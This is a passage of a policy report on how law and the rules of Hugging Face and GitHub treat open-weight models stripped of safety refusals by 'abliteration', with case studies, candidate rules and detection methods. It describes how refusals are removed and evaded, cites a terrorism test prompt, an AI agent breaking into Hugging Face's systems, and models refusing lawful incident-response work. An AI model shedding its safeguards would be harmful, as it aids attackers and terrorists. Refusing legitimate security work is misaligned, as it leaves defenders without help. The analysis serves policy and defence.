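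The Terrorist Content Online Regulation of 2021 is much stricter on time. When a national authority issues a removal order, a hosting service must remove the content or block access to it throughout the EU within one hour. A service that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its global turnover. Terrorist content includes material that incites terrorist offences, recruits for terrorist groups, or gives instruction in weapons or other methods for the purpose of committing such offences. Material published for education, journalism, art or research is exempt.

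The weights of a stripped model probably cannot count as terrorist content, though its outputs could. The model's output depends on the user's request, and the stripped Plover will write recipes as readily as attack plans. An authority might still compare the weights to a bomb manual in a compressed archive, which is also unreadable until opened, but the archive always yields the same manual. The original Plover holds roughly the same knowledge and might reveal it to someone with a good jailbreak, so if a capacity to produce instructions were enough, the one-hour rule could reach ordinary open-weight models as well. The case would be stronger against a model that someone had retrained on terrorist propaganda to act as a recruiter, since its uploader would have built it for a terrorist purpose.

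The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates providers of general-purpose models. A hub that only stores other people's models is not their provider, but someone who modifies a model can become one. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The threshold doesn't take into account how the modification affects safety. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that computing power, so someone can remove all of a model's refusals without becoming a provider.

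### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services where users can encounter content that other users upload. Its definition of content includes data of any description, which would cover model weights. A hub with enough British users would have to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering terrorism content, and remove such content swiftly once aware of it. The regulator, Ofcom, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

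Content is illegal under the Act only if it amounts to an offence. The British offence of disseminating terrorist publications covers matter that people read, hear or watch, a description that fits a model card better than a weight file. Another offence covers records of information likely to be useful to a terrorist. It might apply to a model that contains such information, but it would apply equally to the base model.

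In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of what its users upload. It also protects a site that removes objectionable material in good faith, so a hub can ban models stripped of their refusals. The protection is less certain for applications that run on the hub's own servers, because a court might decide that the hub helped create the applications' answers.

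Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly provide material support, which can include services and expert advice, to a foreign organisation that the government has designated as terrorist. A hub that offers a file to everyone does not normally know that such a group is downloading it. The hub would face far greater legal risk if it learned that a particular account belonged to such a group and kept serving that account. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by letting the group's supporters use their services like anyone else.

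| Jurisdiction and law | Covers hubs? | Covers stripped models? | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: 2024 industry standard | Yes, by name | Yes, through uploaders' promises and known misuse | Require precautions from uploaders, enforce terms, act on misuse, investigate complaints | A$54.6 million per contravention |
| Australia: Digital Duty of Care Act, from late 2027 | Probably, as designated internet services | Not by name in the September draft | In the draft, assess risks and take reasonably practicable precautions | 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater |
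| EU: Digital Services Act | Yes, as hosting services | Only if another law makes the model illegal | Act on notices, give reasons, offer appeals | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: Terrorist Content Online Regulation | Yes, as hosting services | Doubtful for weights, possible for text in a repository | Obey removal orders within one hour | 4% of global turnover |
| EU: AI Act | Not for merely storing others' models | Only after a very large modification | Provider's duties, such as documentation, fall on the modifier | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
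| UK: Online Safety Act | Yes, with enough UK users | Only if the model amounts to an offence | Assess risk, limit exposure, remove illegal content | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater |
| US: Section 230 and material-support law | Yes, mainly as a protection | No specific rule | Do not knowingly support a designated group | Up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies |

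## What hubs' rules say and how they have been applied

The law rarely settles whether a model may stay online after its safety refusals have been removed, so the hub's own rules usually do. Hugging Face and GitHub both ban terrorist content, but their clauses on it don't mention abliteration or the removal of refusals. Moderators have to apply rules written for other material to these models, and Hugging Face has done this unevenly.

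### What Hugging Face restricts

Hugging Face's content policy covers models, datasets, applications and discussions. In August 2026, ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, captured a version dated 10 April 2025. It had recorded no changes by its last capture on 21 October 2026.

ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* reproduces the policy's list of restricted content, which includes "Terrorist Content or Content that glorifies violence, suffering, or humiliation". That line doesn't define terrorist content or make an exception for research. It plainly covers a model card that praises a massacre, but weights fit it as poorly as they fit the legal definitions. A moderator could reasonably apply it to a model retrained on jihadist propaganda to produce more of it, but hardly to a general model that had merely lost its refusals.

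Hugging Face's policy also has a clause on computer attacks. As quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, it bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". The word "designed" makes the first ban depend on the maker's purpose, and as Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, someone who strips out a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for attacks. The second ban is broader, since a model that writes ransomware on request arguably generates malicious code whatever its maker intended. But many unaltered coding models would do the same for a user with a good cover story, so a literal reading would ban much of what the hub exists to share. The clause also covers only attacks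 on computers, so it doesn't apply to a model that explains explosives.

Hugging Face may moderate content outside its listed categories as machine learning advances, with consent as "a core value" (ConductAtlas, *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*). When the company rewrote the policy in June 2023, it said it was considering what users see on the site and how models represent people's identities and expressions (Hugging Face, *Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). Consent helps moderators judge deepfakes and cloned voices, but it is little help with a model that explains bomb-making, because the people at risk never appear in the model or on the site.

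Hugging Face's broadest power is in its general *Terms of Service* (2022), which let the company remove content "at our sole discretion" if it has a concern, and close an account without cause or notice. ConductAtlas (2026) found the removal clause still in place in May 2026. Hugging Face therefore needs no new rule to take down every stripped model on the site, but it has not published a standard that producers could use to predict which models it will remove.

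In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face said it would pay attention to the origin of a model or dataset, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it. For the version of Plover with its refusals removed, a moderator would ask who removed them and why, whether the producer gates downloads or warns about the risks, and whether anyone has misused the model. These questions are sensible, but the company didn't say which answers would lead it to remove a model.

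### The duty to reduce terrorist misuse

eSafety pressed for the clause that bears most directly on terrorism. Before uploading "any content to the Hub, particularly any ML Artifacts", users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

This duty appears to bind uploaders everywhere, because the clause has no geographical limit and eSafety describes the change as applying to "all account holders". ConductAtlas labels the clause as one about "Australian users", but it warns that a model generated its summary of the policy and that no person read it, so the label is weaker evidence than the clause itself.

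The Australian standard requires the promise for models, but Hugging Face requires it for any content, which would include a dataset or a program for removing refusals. Hugging Face's timing is narrower, though, because users must take the steps "before uploading". A producer who published a stripped model in 2024 could therefore argue that the duty came too late to cover it. That argument would protect only a small share of the abliterated models now on the site, since their number grew about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026, according to NPR's figures.

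The larger problem is that the clause doesn't define "appropriate" steps. A determined user could get propaganda from almost any capable language model, so the distinction between a developer whose refusal training is weak and a producer who deliberately removed refusals depends on what counts as appropriate. Hugging Face has left that decision to its moderators.

### Reports, sanctions and appeals

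According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a person who reports a repository chooses a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else) and describes the problem. The site then opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

Making reports public helps in an ordinary dispute, because the uploader can answer and other users can add evidence. In a terrorism case it is awkward, because it warns the uploader. If the reporter describes what the model produced, every reader also learns that the model gives dangerous answers. None of the available reasons for reporting mentions terrorism, so staff would have to read the descriptions to find the urgent reports.

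ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the possible sanctions. Staff can:

- ask the uploader to cooperate or change the content
- "unrank" it
- add a "Not For All Audiences" tag
- restrict interactions
- remove it or disable access to it
- suspend or close the account

Some of these actions suit a stripped model better than others. A producer can delete attack instructions from a model card on request, but restoring the refusals would defeat the purpose of the model. The policy's entry on unranking is only the phrase "Unranking the Content", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026). If unranking means moving a model down the site's listings, it could reduce casual downloads without deleting anything, since users find these models by searching. The list doesn't include gating, although the Australian standard gives limiting access as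 an example of appropriate action on a misused model. Hugging Face could still gate a model, because the list is not exhaustive.

An uploader who objects can send Hugging Face arguments and evidence, and the company commits to reviewing the complaint. The policy sets no deadline for a reply. Hugging Face also promises to participate in good faith if a user goes to an outside body under EU law, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*.

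### GitHub's rules

GitHub forbids any project "designed for" making violent extremist propaganda with language models or other synthetic-media tools, and any project that promotes or even suggests doing so. A project that wasn't built for propaganda can therefore still break the rule if its documentation suggests that use.

GitHub judges a project in context. It may consider how the maintainers have configured and marketed the project, what the documentation contains, which outside sites it links to, what support the maintainers give, and any other fact that makes a prohibited use more likely. A tool that removes refusals from models would probably pass if its documentation were neutral. GitHub would have grounds to remove the same code if the maintainer used a recruitment leaflet as the sample output, or helped a user in the discussion pages to produce one.

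Moderators can assess these factors by reading the site. This partly answers GitHub's objection, in correspondence in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), that it cannot detect misuse of models it does not run. The objection holds for private use, but moderators can see when a project's own pages promote propaganda.

The AI rule covers only the creation of content, so it would not apply to a project that helped someone choose a target. GitHub's general terrorism policy might apply, since it bans "code, scripts, guides, or instructions that facilitate" terrorist or violent extremist activities. "Facilitate" does not clearly require intent, and a broad reading would cover encryption software and mapping tools as well as models whose refusals have been removed. GitHub can also suspend users on credible evidence of their conduct elsewhere, such as membership of a designated terrorist organisation.

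GitHub's policy has an exception for research, training data, journalism and counter-terrorism work. Users must keep such material to a minimum and place it in a clear context. GitHub may still remove it if it sees a risk of misuse, so the exception does not guarantee that security researchers can keep their material up.

| | Hugging Face | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Restricts "Terrorist Content" and content that glorifies violence | Bans content and conduct that further terrorism or violent extremism |
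| AI and extremist material | Uploaders must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk of pro-terror output | Bans projects that promote or suggest using AI to create extremist propaganda |
| Abliteration in these clauses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| What moderators weigh | The purpose of the content and the uploader's precautions | Configuration, marketing, documentation, links and support |
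| Exception for research | None in the line on terrorist content | Limited, and GitHub may override it |
| Sanctions | From a request for changes to closing the account | Removal, account bans and reports to police |

### Earlier decisions about models

In an early case in June 2022, Hugging Face had to decide how to handle GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, which is notorious for racism and far-right politics. Kilcher had also let bots post the model's output there. Hugging Face at first left the weights available because researchers might learn from them, but switched off the feature that let visitors run the model on its page. It later disabled downloads too. The company made separate decisions about running the model for the public and distributing its weights, a distinction that would also be useful for models whose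 refusals have been removed.

GPT-4chan was easier to judge than most stripped models. Kilcher had trained it on hateful posts and published a video about what the bots did, so moderators knew where its behaviour came from and how he had used it. Someone who abliterates a model adds no extremist material to it, and moderators rarely learn what users do with the result.

In a later case, Hugging Face took down several models that imitated the voice of Chinese president Xi Jinping, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder who removed one of them said that creating models for "political purposes" broke the terms of a separate piece of software underlying the model, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. Both reasons applied equally to models of President Joe Biden singing, which stayed up. China was blocking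 Hugging Face at the time, and the company called the block "regrettable". Applying a general rule to one leader and not another invites suspicion of a political motive, though none of this proves one.

The co-founder's first reason was in effect a licensing argument, and hubs could use the same argument against stripped models. A developer can forbid terrorist use or the removal of safeguards in a model's licence, and a hub can take down derivatives that break it. But a hub might then remove one model and keep another that is equally dangerous, because their base models have different licences. Hubs have also restricted access, used automated scanning, and made policy in the open, as Hugging Face does when it turns a report into a public discussion.

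Scanning works best when the forbidden content is a recognisable object in a file. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that carried malicious content. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. The researcher published the findings on 27 November. Two days later, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) reported that the hub had blocked them.

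At least two of the five were advertised as "uncensored", but the problem was a hidden program that could give an attacker control of the user's computer, which plainly breaks the ban on transmitting malicious code. The episode shows that Hugging Face can act within days when someone reports a specific violation of a clear rule. A model's failure to refuse is a different kind of evidence, because the model is doing what its producer openly promised.

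### The October 2026 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its producer had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed this model and not others like it.

The base model was capable enough for the removal of its refusals to matter. Anthropic had found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

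The model was probably removed because of its name. A model that its producer markets for offensive cyber operations comes close to being "designed" to gain unauthorised access, in the policy's words. In November, the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, with no attack purpose in its name. Its producer claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and Hugging Face may also have taken this into account.

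Neither point explains why the company let another account keep its GLM-5.3 derivative online. That model's description said it was "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. If marketing had been the criterion for removal, this model should have been removed too. Perhaps someone reported the first model and nobody reported the second. The company may have given the first model's producer its reasons privately, as EU law can require, but that wouldn't show other producers what is allowed.

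Even the removed model's label was ambiguous, because security specialists hired to find weaknesses in a company's systems by attacking them call their work "offensive security". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove models' refusals themselves, but saw distributing the results to everyone as different. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped lay the foundations for abliteration, felt "a bit torn".

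A test based on marketing would accomplish even less for terrorism. Producers can openly advertise a model for "offensive cyber" because it has lawful customers, but few would advertise one for terrorist attacks. An ordinary model with its refusals removed answers questions about explosives along with everything else, and it doesn't need a terrorism label to attract users.

The duty to minimise pro-terror risk applies however a model is marketed, and it is the clause that gives Hugging Face the broadest grounds to act. Yet in July the hub held more than 6,500 models whose tags or names indicated that their safeguards had been removed, and many were still there in November. If Hugging Face read the duty strictly, most of these models' producers would have had to show what precautions they had taken. The models' continued presence suggests that the company either reads the duty loosely or waits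 for a complaint before applying it.

### Clear rules that Hugging Face has not enforced

Clearer wording alone would not close this gap. Hugging Face explicitly restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent", but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Many had this purpose in their file names, so staff could have found them with a simple text search.

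Civitai, a hub for image models, adopted a stricter rule in May 2025, banning models that depict real people. Users had already copied many of them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced the copies to Hugging Face. An archive site let anyone enter the name, old address or digital fingerprint of a deleted Civitai model and get a link to a copy. The site's index was public, so Hugging Face could have used it to find the copies.

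These sexual models are easier to judge than stripped language models, because their names and sample images often make the subject and purpose clear. Hugging Face still left them online until reporters investigated, and in some cases the reporters did searches that a moderator could have done. Enforcing a new clause on stripped models would depend on the same staff and reports, and the staff would have to make a harder judgement about far less visible harm.

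## Drafting a rule confined to terrorist misuse

Hugging Face's duty to take "appropriate steps" leaves producers unsure what it requires. A hub that wanted a more definite rule would have to say which stripped models it restricts because of terrorism, which is hard because removing refusals affects every subject. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request, as Stokel-Walker explains. A producer who disables that part changes the model's answers about explosives, lock-picking, drug doses and sex scenes. If a thriller writer and a terrorist ran the same software on the invented model Plover, they could upload identical files.

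A hub can adopt a rule because of terrorism, but it can't easily limit the rule's effects to terrorists. If it deletes the stripped Plover because someone used it to plan an attack, the thriller writer loses the model too. A rule about models made for terrorists would cover very few uploads, but extending it to models that terrorists might find useful would cover thousands, including many that nobody has altered.

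A producer could retrain a stripped model to refuse a few kinds of request, such as those about mass-casualty weapons, while leaving it unrestricted on everything else. This could plausibly count as an "appropriate step", but another user could remove the new refusals as easily as the producer removed the old ones.

### Four possible triggers

A rule needs a trigger, the fact about a model that makes the rule apply. The simplest trigger is the technique, so that the rule would cover any abliterated model. Moderators would not have to judge anyone's motives. According to NCITE research reported by WYSU, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those stripped of their safeguards by other methods. The rule would therefore cover most stripped models, but producers could escape it by retraining models instead. It would also miss a model retrained on jihadist propaganda, and the two unaltered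 Mistral models that ranked alongside the stripped ones in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. The burden would fall almost entirely on people with no known connection to terrorism.

A hub could instead base the rule on the purpose the uploader advertises. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar measure, limiting access to models that someone has trained specifically for "harmful purposes". Such a rule would burden few people, mostly security testers who describe their work bluntly. But it would miss any general-purpose stripped model, which is what an attacker would probably choose. And if producers risked losing their models by labelling them honestly, many would leave the label off, and the hub would no longer have its easiest way of finding stripped models.

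Tested behaviour is the only trigger that depends on what a user would get from the model. The hub gives the model terrorism requests and applies the rule if the model helps. Some prompts in Tech Against Terrorism's October run began "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm", according to CBS News, which ruled out an innocent reading of the request. If the test is accurate, it catches models with no label, but it also catches ordinary models. Most of the models in that run failed, so a hub that adopted the same pass mark would have to restrict much of what it hosts.

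Comparing each model with its base model would help, since abliteration took Llama 3.1 8B from 97 points to about 3. A hub could restrict models that score below 20 and have dropped by at least 30 points (these thresholds are only illustrations). This rule would cover the stripped Llama model as well as one that had gone from 50 to 3. A rule based only on a drop of at least 60 points would miss the second model, although it helps just as readily. Neither rule would restrict an unaltered model, because it has no earlier score to fall from. The comparison fails if the hub can't tell which base model an upload came from.

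The hub bears most of the burden of testing. It needs people who can judge whether an answer about explosives is correct, and it ends up with a collection of attack instructions. In Britain, possessing such instructions without a reasonable excuse can be a crime.

The last candidate is a breach of the base model's licence. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.2 forbids both terrorist use and the removal of safety measures, so a hub could take down a stripped version without deciding whether it was connected to terrorism. But many licences have no such terms. Forkast reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and share a work if they keep the copyright notice. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion weights, 93 times as many as Plover. A hub that relied on licences would remove a small stripped Llama that nobody had misused but keep a stripped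 GLM 5.2 that included the copyright notice.

Developers would also decide, through their licences, whose derivatives the hub removed. After its planned purchase of Hugging Face, Nvidia would write some of those licences and enforce them on its own site. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, a study of how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai moderate models, Gorwa and Veale (2024) called hubs' use of licensing "creative but potentially unsustainable".

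### The case for open access

Refusals have obstructed lawful work by Hugging Face's own staff. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure in July. The attacker took more than 17,000 actions, according to SC Media, and the security team wanted AI to help analyse them. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 29 July 2026). An earlier Fortune story (2026) quoted the company's complaint that the safeguards on such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own servers. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves, partly to avoid being locked out and partly to keep stolen credentials from leaving their systems.

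This is good evidence for open weights but weaker evidence for models stripped of their refusals, because GLM 5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model and nobody had to remove its refusals. The work also concerned computer attacks, so a rule limited to help with bombings or terrorist recruitment would not have hindered the team.

Researchers have a stronger case for access to the stripped models. Arditi and colleagues learned how refusals work by switching them off. Most of the evidence for restricting stripped models also comes from people, such as Sokhansanj, who could download them freely. Researchers could strip models on their own machines, but then they wouldn't be studying the ones the public downloads.

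Novelists, historians and ordinary users with awkward questions also meet needless refusals. Nobody has measured how many people turn to stripped models for this reason. Many could probably get help from an ordinary model by explaining why they are asking, so a stripped model mainly saves them from having to do so. Other lawful uses are unrelated to security or scholarship. WYSU reported that several people on X said they used abliterated models to make pornography.

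The tool developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann objects to a few big AI companies setting the limits for everyone. Weidmann calls the result a "stifling intellectual climate" and fears that power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models. After the July attack, the investor David Sacks made a related complaint about a "duopoly" of closed labs whose models refuse security work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

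Weidmann's argument also has some force against a hub's rule. Governments and large companies can remove the refusals from any model they like, so a ban on sharing the modified models would most affect people who lack their staff and computers. But the argument is about who should set limits, and it doesn't show that every limit is wrong. Someone could share Weidmann's distrust of a few AI companies and still want a hub to delete a model that a terrorist group had built for recruitment.

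### Stripping a model and distributing it

Defenders of open access also argue that a ban would be pointless, because determined users can remove a model's refusals themselves. The most popular tool can do this in minutes, and Weidmann is working to keep it available if hubs take down abliterated models.

Alan Woodward, the Surrey cybersecurity expert, treats mass distribution as a separate act. He told Stokel-Walker that stripped models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and suggested "some conversations with the likes of Hugging Face", which falls short of proposing a ban. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". He worries that open-weight models are now almost as good as the leading closed ones, so anyone, whatever their intent, can get that capability with no safeguards. Arditi is undecided.

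Woodward's distinction is sound. The producer of a stripped Plover removes the refusals once, and 10,000 people can then use the model without learning how to remove them. Some of those people would have given up if their first search had found nothing. Gorwa and Veale add that a model can do more damage than a single piece of harmful content, because someone can connect it to an automated system that keeps producing harmful content.

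However, the ease of stripping affects novelists as well as attackers. If stripping takes a few minutes, a ban on the finished model delays both by only that long. If it is difficult enough to put off an impulsive attacker, it will put off novelists too. The case for a ban therefore depends on how many of the people it would deter are dangerous, which nobody knows. If one of the 10,000 people who downloaded the stripped Plover were planning an attack, a ban would inconvenience 9,999 others to slow that one down. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model would have helped the attacker.

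The answer may differ for very large models. GLM 5.2 takes up about 372 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, and stripping it requires rented servers and more skill than stripping Plover, so a finished copy on a hub saves other people much more work. Fewer people can run the model, but it gives those people a far more knowledgeable assistant. A hub worried about distribution therefore has more reason to examine large stripped models than the thousands of small ones.

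### Testing whether a restriction is proportionate

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to apply their own rules proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. For models stripped of their safety refusals, a hub could consider how strong the evidence of a terrorist link is, how severe the harm could be, whether a restriction would reduce it, and whether a milder measure would be just as effective.

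Evidence of a link can come from the uploader's statements, the training data or a documented plot. An upload by a known member of a terrorist organisation would be strong evidence. The pro-ISIS chat-room user's claim is weak evidence against any particular model, because nobody has established which model the user meant. A model's ability to answer questions about bombs is not evidence of a link.

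Severity depends on whether a model's answers work and what someone could do with them. Accurate instructions for a chemical weapon are far more serious than a slogan anyone could write.

Restricting a model may do little if the same file is on other sites, but it may do more if the hub is the only easy source or if most users find the model by searching the hub for "uncensored". A hub can act against a terrorist group's own model even when copies exist elsewhere, because knowingly serving the group is wrong in itself and may be a crime. That reasoning doesn't extend to a general-purpose model with no known link to a terrorist group, so the hub needs some reason to think that restricting it will reduce terrorist misuse.

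Hugging Face considered milder measures before its staff blocked all access to GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale recount that three days after the upload, the chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to leave the model online if its creator explained its limitations more fully and made it harder for non-technical visitors to use, by disabling the page where they could run it and the one-click deployment feature. The company had no content policy for such cases at the time, so it had to decide both the standard and the penalty as it went along.

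With the stripped Plover, a hub could first correct the model card, then remove the model from search results, then require users to accept terms, then approve each download individually, and delete the model only as a last step. Gating would mainly stop people who want the model immediately and anonymously, some of whom have innocent reasons for wanting privacy. It wouldn't stop a patient attacker, who could lie about their purpose to a moderator as easily as to a chatbot.

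### Five invented uploads

Suppose Plover's licence forbids terrorist use and the removal of safeguards, while another invented model, Dunlin, has a permissive licence with neither term. Five uploads reach a hub in the same week:

- An individual uploads an abliterated Plover with an honest label and no stated purpose.
- Another account uploads an abliterated Dunlin as a "creative writing assistant", doesn't say that anyone has altered it and leaves the base-model field blank.
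- A supporter of Islamic State retrains Dunlin on the group's propaganda and offers it on the model card as a tool for recruiting fighters.
- A university team abliterates Plover so that it will write mock extremist posts, which the team uses to train detection software. The team approves each download by hand.
- A start-up uploads its own new model, which nobody has altered, but whose refusal training is so weak that it answers most questions about attacks.

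The table applies each trigger literally. The last column gives the result of the proportionality test.

| Upload | Technique (abliteration) | Advertised terrorist purpose | Fails terrorism test | Breaks base licence | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled stripped Plover | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Keep it; require approval for downloads if it gives accurate help with mass-casualty attacks |
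| Unlabelled stripped Dunlin | Yes, if the hub recognises it | No | Yes | No | Require an accurate label, then treat it like the labelled Plover |
| Islamic State recruiter | No | Yes | Yes | No | Delete it, close the account, keep evidence for police |
| University research model | Yes | No, though a keyword search would flag it | Yes | Yes | Keep it, with the team's existing approval of downloads |
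| Start-up's weak model | No | No | Yes | No | Tell the developer; restrict it only if severe harm is likely |

The licence trigger gives the worst results. It removes the university's model and leaves the recruiter online, because Dunlin's developer chose a permissive licence. The technique trigger also misses the recruiter, since its maker retrained the model instead of abliterating it. The advertised-purpose trigger identifies only the recruiter, but it works only because the maker carelessly described the model's purpose. The behaviour test flags all five models, so a hub can use it to choose models for review but not to decide which ones to delete.

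A hub could therefore use tests to find models and require evidence of a terrorist link before deleting them. A draft might read:

> The hub deletes a model if good evidence shows that its uploader made or shared it to help people commit, prepare or recruit for terrorist acts. The hub may require approval for downloads of a modified model if tests show that it gives accurate help with mass-casualty attacks when its base model refuses to. The hub does not restrict a model merely because someone has removed its refusals or because it deals with terrorism.

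Because this draft is confined to terrorism, it would leave most stripped models online. Critics who see mass distribution itself as the danger would find that unacceptable. Another weakness is that a stripped model made from a base with weak refusals could escape the approval requirement, because the base model would already give the same answers.

The draft would not be enough in Australia either, where a hub has to enforce uploaders' promises to take precautions even when nobody has misused the model. A hub could publish a short list of accepted precautions, such as approving downloads or restoring refusals on mass-casualty weapons. The producer of the labelled Plover would then have to choose one. This requirement would affect far more people than the draft's deletion clause, but they could still share their models.

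### How a terrorism rule could spread

A hub that has built a system to test models on terrorism can use it for any other subject by changing the prompts. There is already pressure to do so. In April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that people could use such software to "manipulate people, destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction". Only the last of these is close to terrorism, and a rule against models that can manipulate people could cover almost any chatbot.

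The meaning of "terrorist" can expand too. Australia's draft Digital Duty of Care bill widened the category to include any praise of a terrorist act. Governments also apply the word to their opponents. In 2022 Russia's financial monitoring agency put Meta, which develops Llama, on its list of terrorists and extremists. A hub that followed every national list would have to treat Meta as a terrorist organisation. Gorwa and Veale found that outside parties already press hubs to remove particular models, and they identify government security agencies as one possible source of this pressure.

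A narrow definition is the best protection against overreach. The draft refers to committing, preparing and recruiting for terrorist acts, so it wouldn't cover a model trained to argue for a separatist cause or to criticise a government's counter-terrorism policy. The hub would also need to define a terrorist act as violence against people, intended to intimidate a population or coerce a government. Otherwise a government could describe sabotage at a protest as terrorism and demand the removal of the organisers' model.

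If the rule names the designation lists that count, a hub can't choose lists case by case. The UN's counter-terrorism sanctions list would exclude Meta, but it would also exclude most far-right groups, because it covers only Islamic State, al-Qaida and groups associated with them. No list helps with people who act alone, such as the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. A hub could treat membership of a listed group as sufficient evidence of a link and require other evidence for everyone else, such as a plan, a threat or a model built for an attack.

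An exemption for research has to work for people outside universities, who do much of the testing of stripped models. But if the hub accepted anyone's claim to be a researcher, it would repeat the mistake of the chatbots that answered anyone who made that claim. The hub could instead ask questions that an independent researcher can answer as well as a professor can: what the model is for, who can download it and whether the uploader has limited the dangerous material to what the work requires.

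An expiry date would force the hub to justify the rule again, perhaps after a year, by reporting how often it had applied the rule and what evidence it had. Expiry dates often fail in practice. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry dates may work better for restrictions on individual models. A model that gives unusual help today will probably be weaker than ordinary free models within a year or two, and restricting it would then burden users for no benefit.

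Outside reviewers could check whether the hub was applying the rule beyond terrorist misuse by tracking the share of removals with documented evidence of a terrorist link. If that share fell from nine in ten to five in ten, the hub would be using the rule for something else. Reviewers would also need to see the reports the hub had rejected, since uneven enforcement is hard to detect from removals alone. The reviewers' independence would matter more after the sale to Nvidia. The certified outside bodies that hear disputes under EU law take one case at a time and might not notice a trend.

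## Recognising a model whose refusals have been removed

To apply a rule to models whose refusals have been removed, a hub has to find them among millions of uploads that its staff have never run. Their weight files look like any others, but the hub can read what the uploader wrote, check which models and datasets the upload came from, and compare the uploaded model's answers to test prompts with those of its base model. It makes sense to collect the evidence in that order, because reading a model card takes almost no effort, while running a model takes minutes on an expensive machine.

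### Names, tags and model cards

The easiest method is a keyword search. The list in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* includes obvious terms such as "uncensored" and vaguer ones such as "unlock", "freed" and "role-play". Searching for the vaguer terms finds more models whose refusals have been removed, but also many whose refusals nobody meant to remove.

For its survey *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, looked through the accounts of known producers, and collected 17,727 candidate repositories. GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 5,367 of them, or 30%.

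*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a word search on a set of models, half uncensored and half safety-trained. The search classified 74% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Judging by the paper's figures, most of the errors were false alarms, perhaps because official model cards also warn about offensive output.

A label saying that a model's refusals have been removed can also be wrong. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, checked 71 models with such labels and found that 14 still refused harmful requests.

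Labels are also voluntary. Once a hub penalises labelled models, producers will drop the labels, and a search will find only models from careless or inactive accounts. A hub can slow this by penalising missing labels instead of honest ones, which would give the producer of the stripped Plover a reason to keep describing it accurately.

### Links to known stripped models and datasets

A model card that doesn't mention safety may still list the base model or the training data. Lin and colleagues describe a card that listed a dataset of toxic answers and a base model without safeguards, so a reader could guess that the model's refusals had been removed. They built a program, UFinder, to make such inferences automatically.

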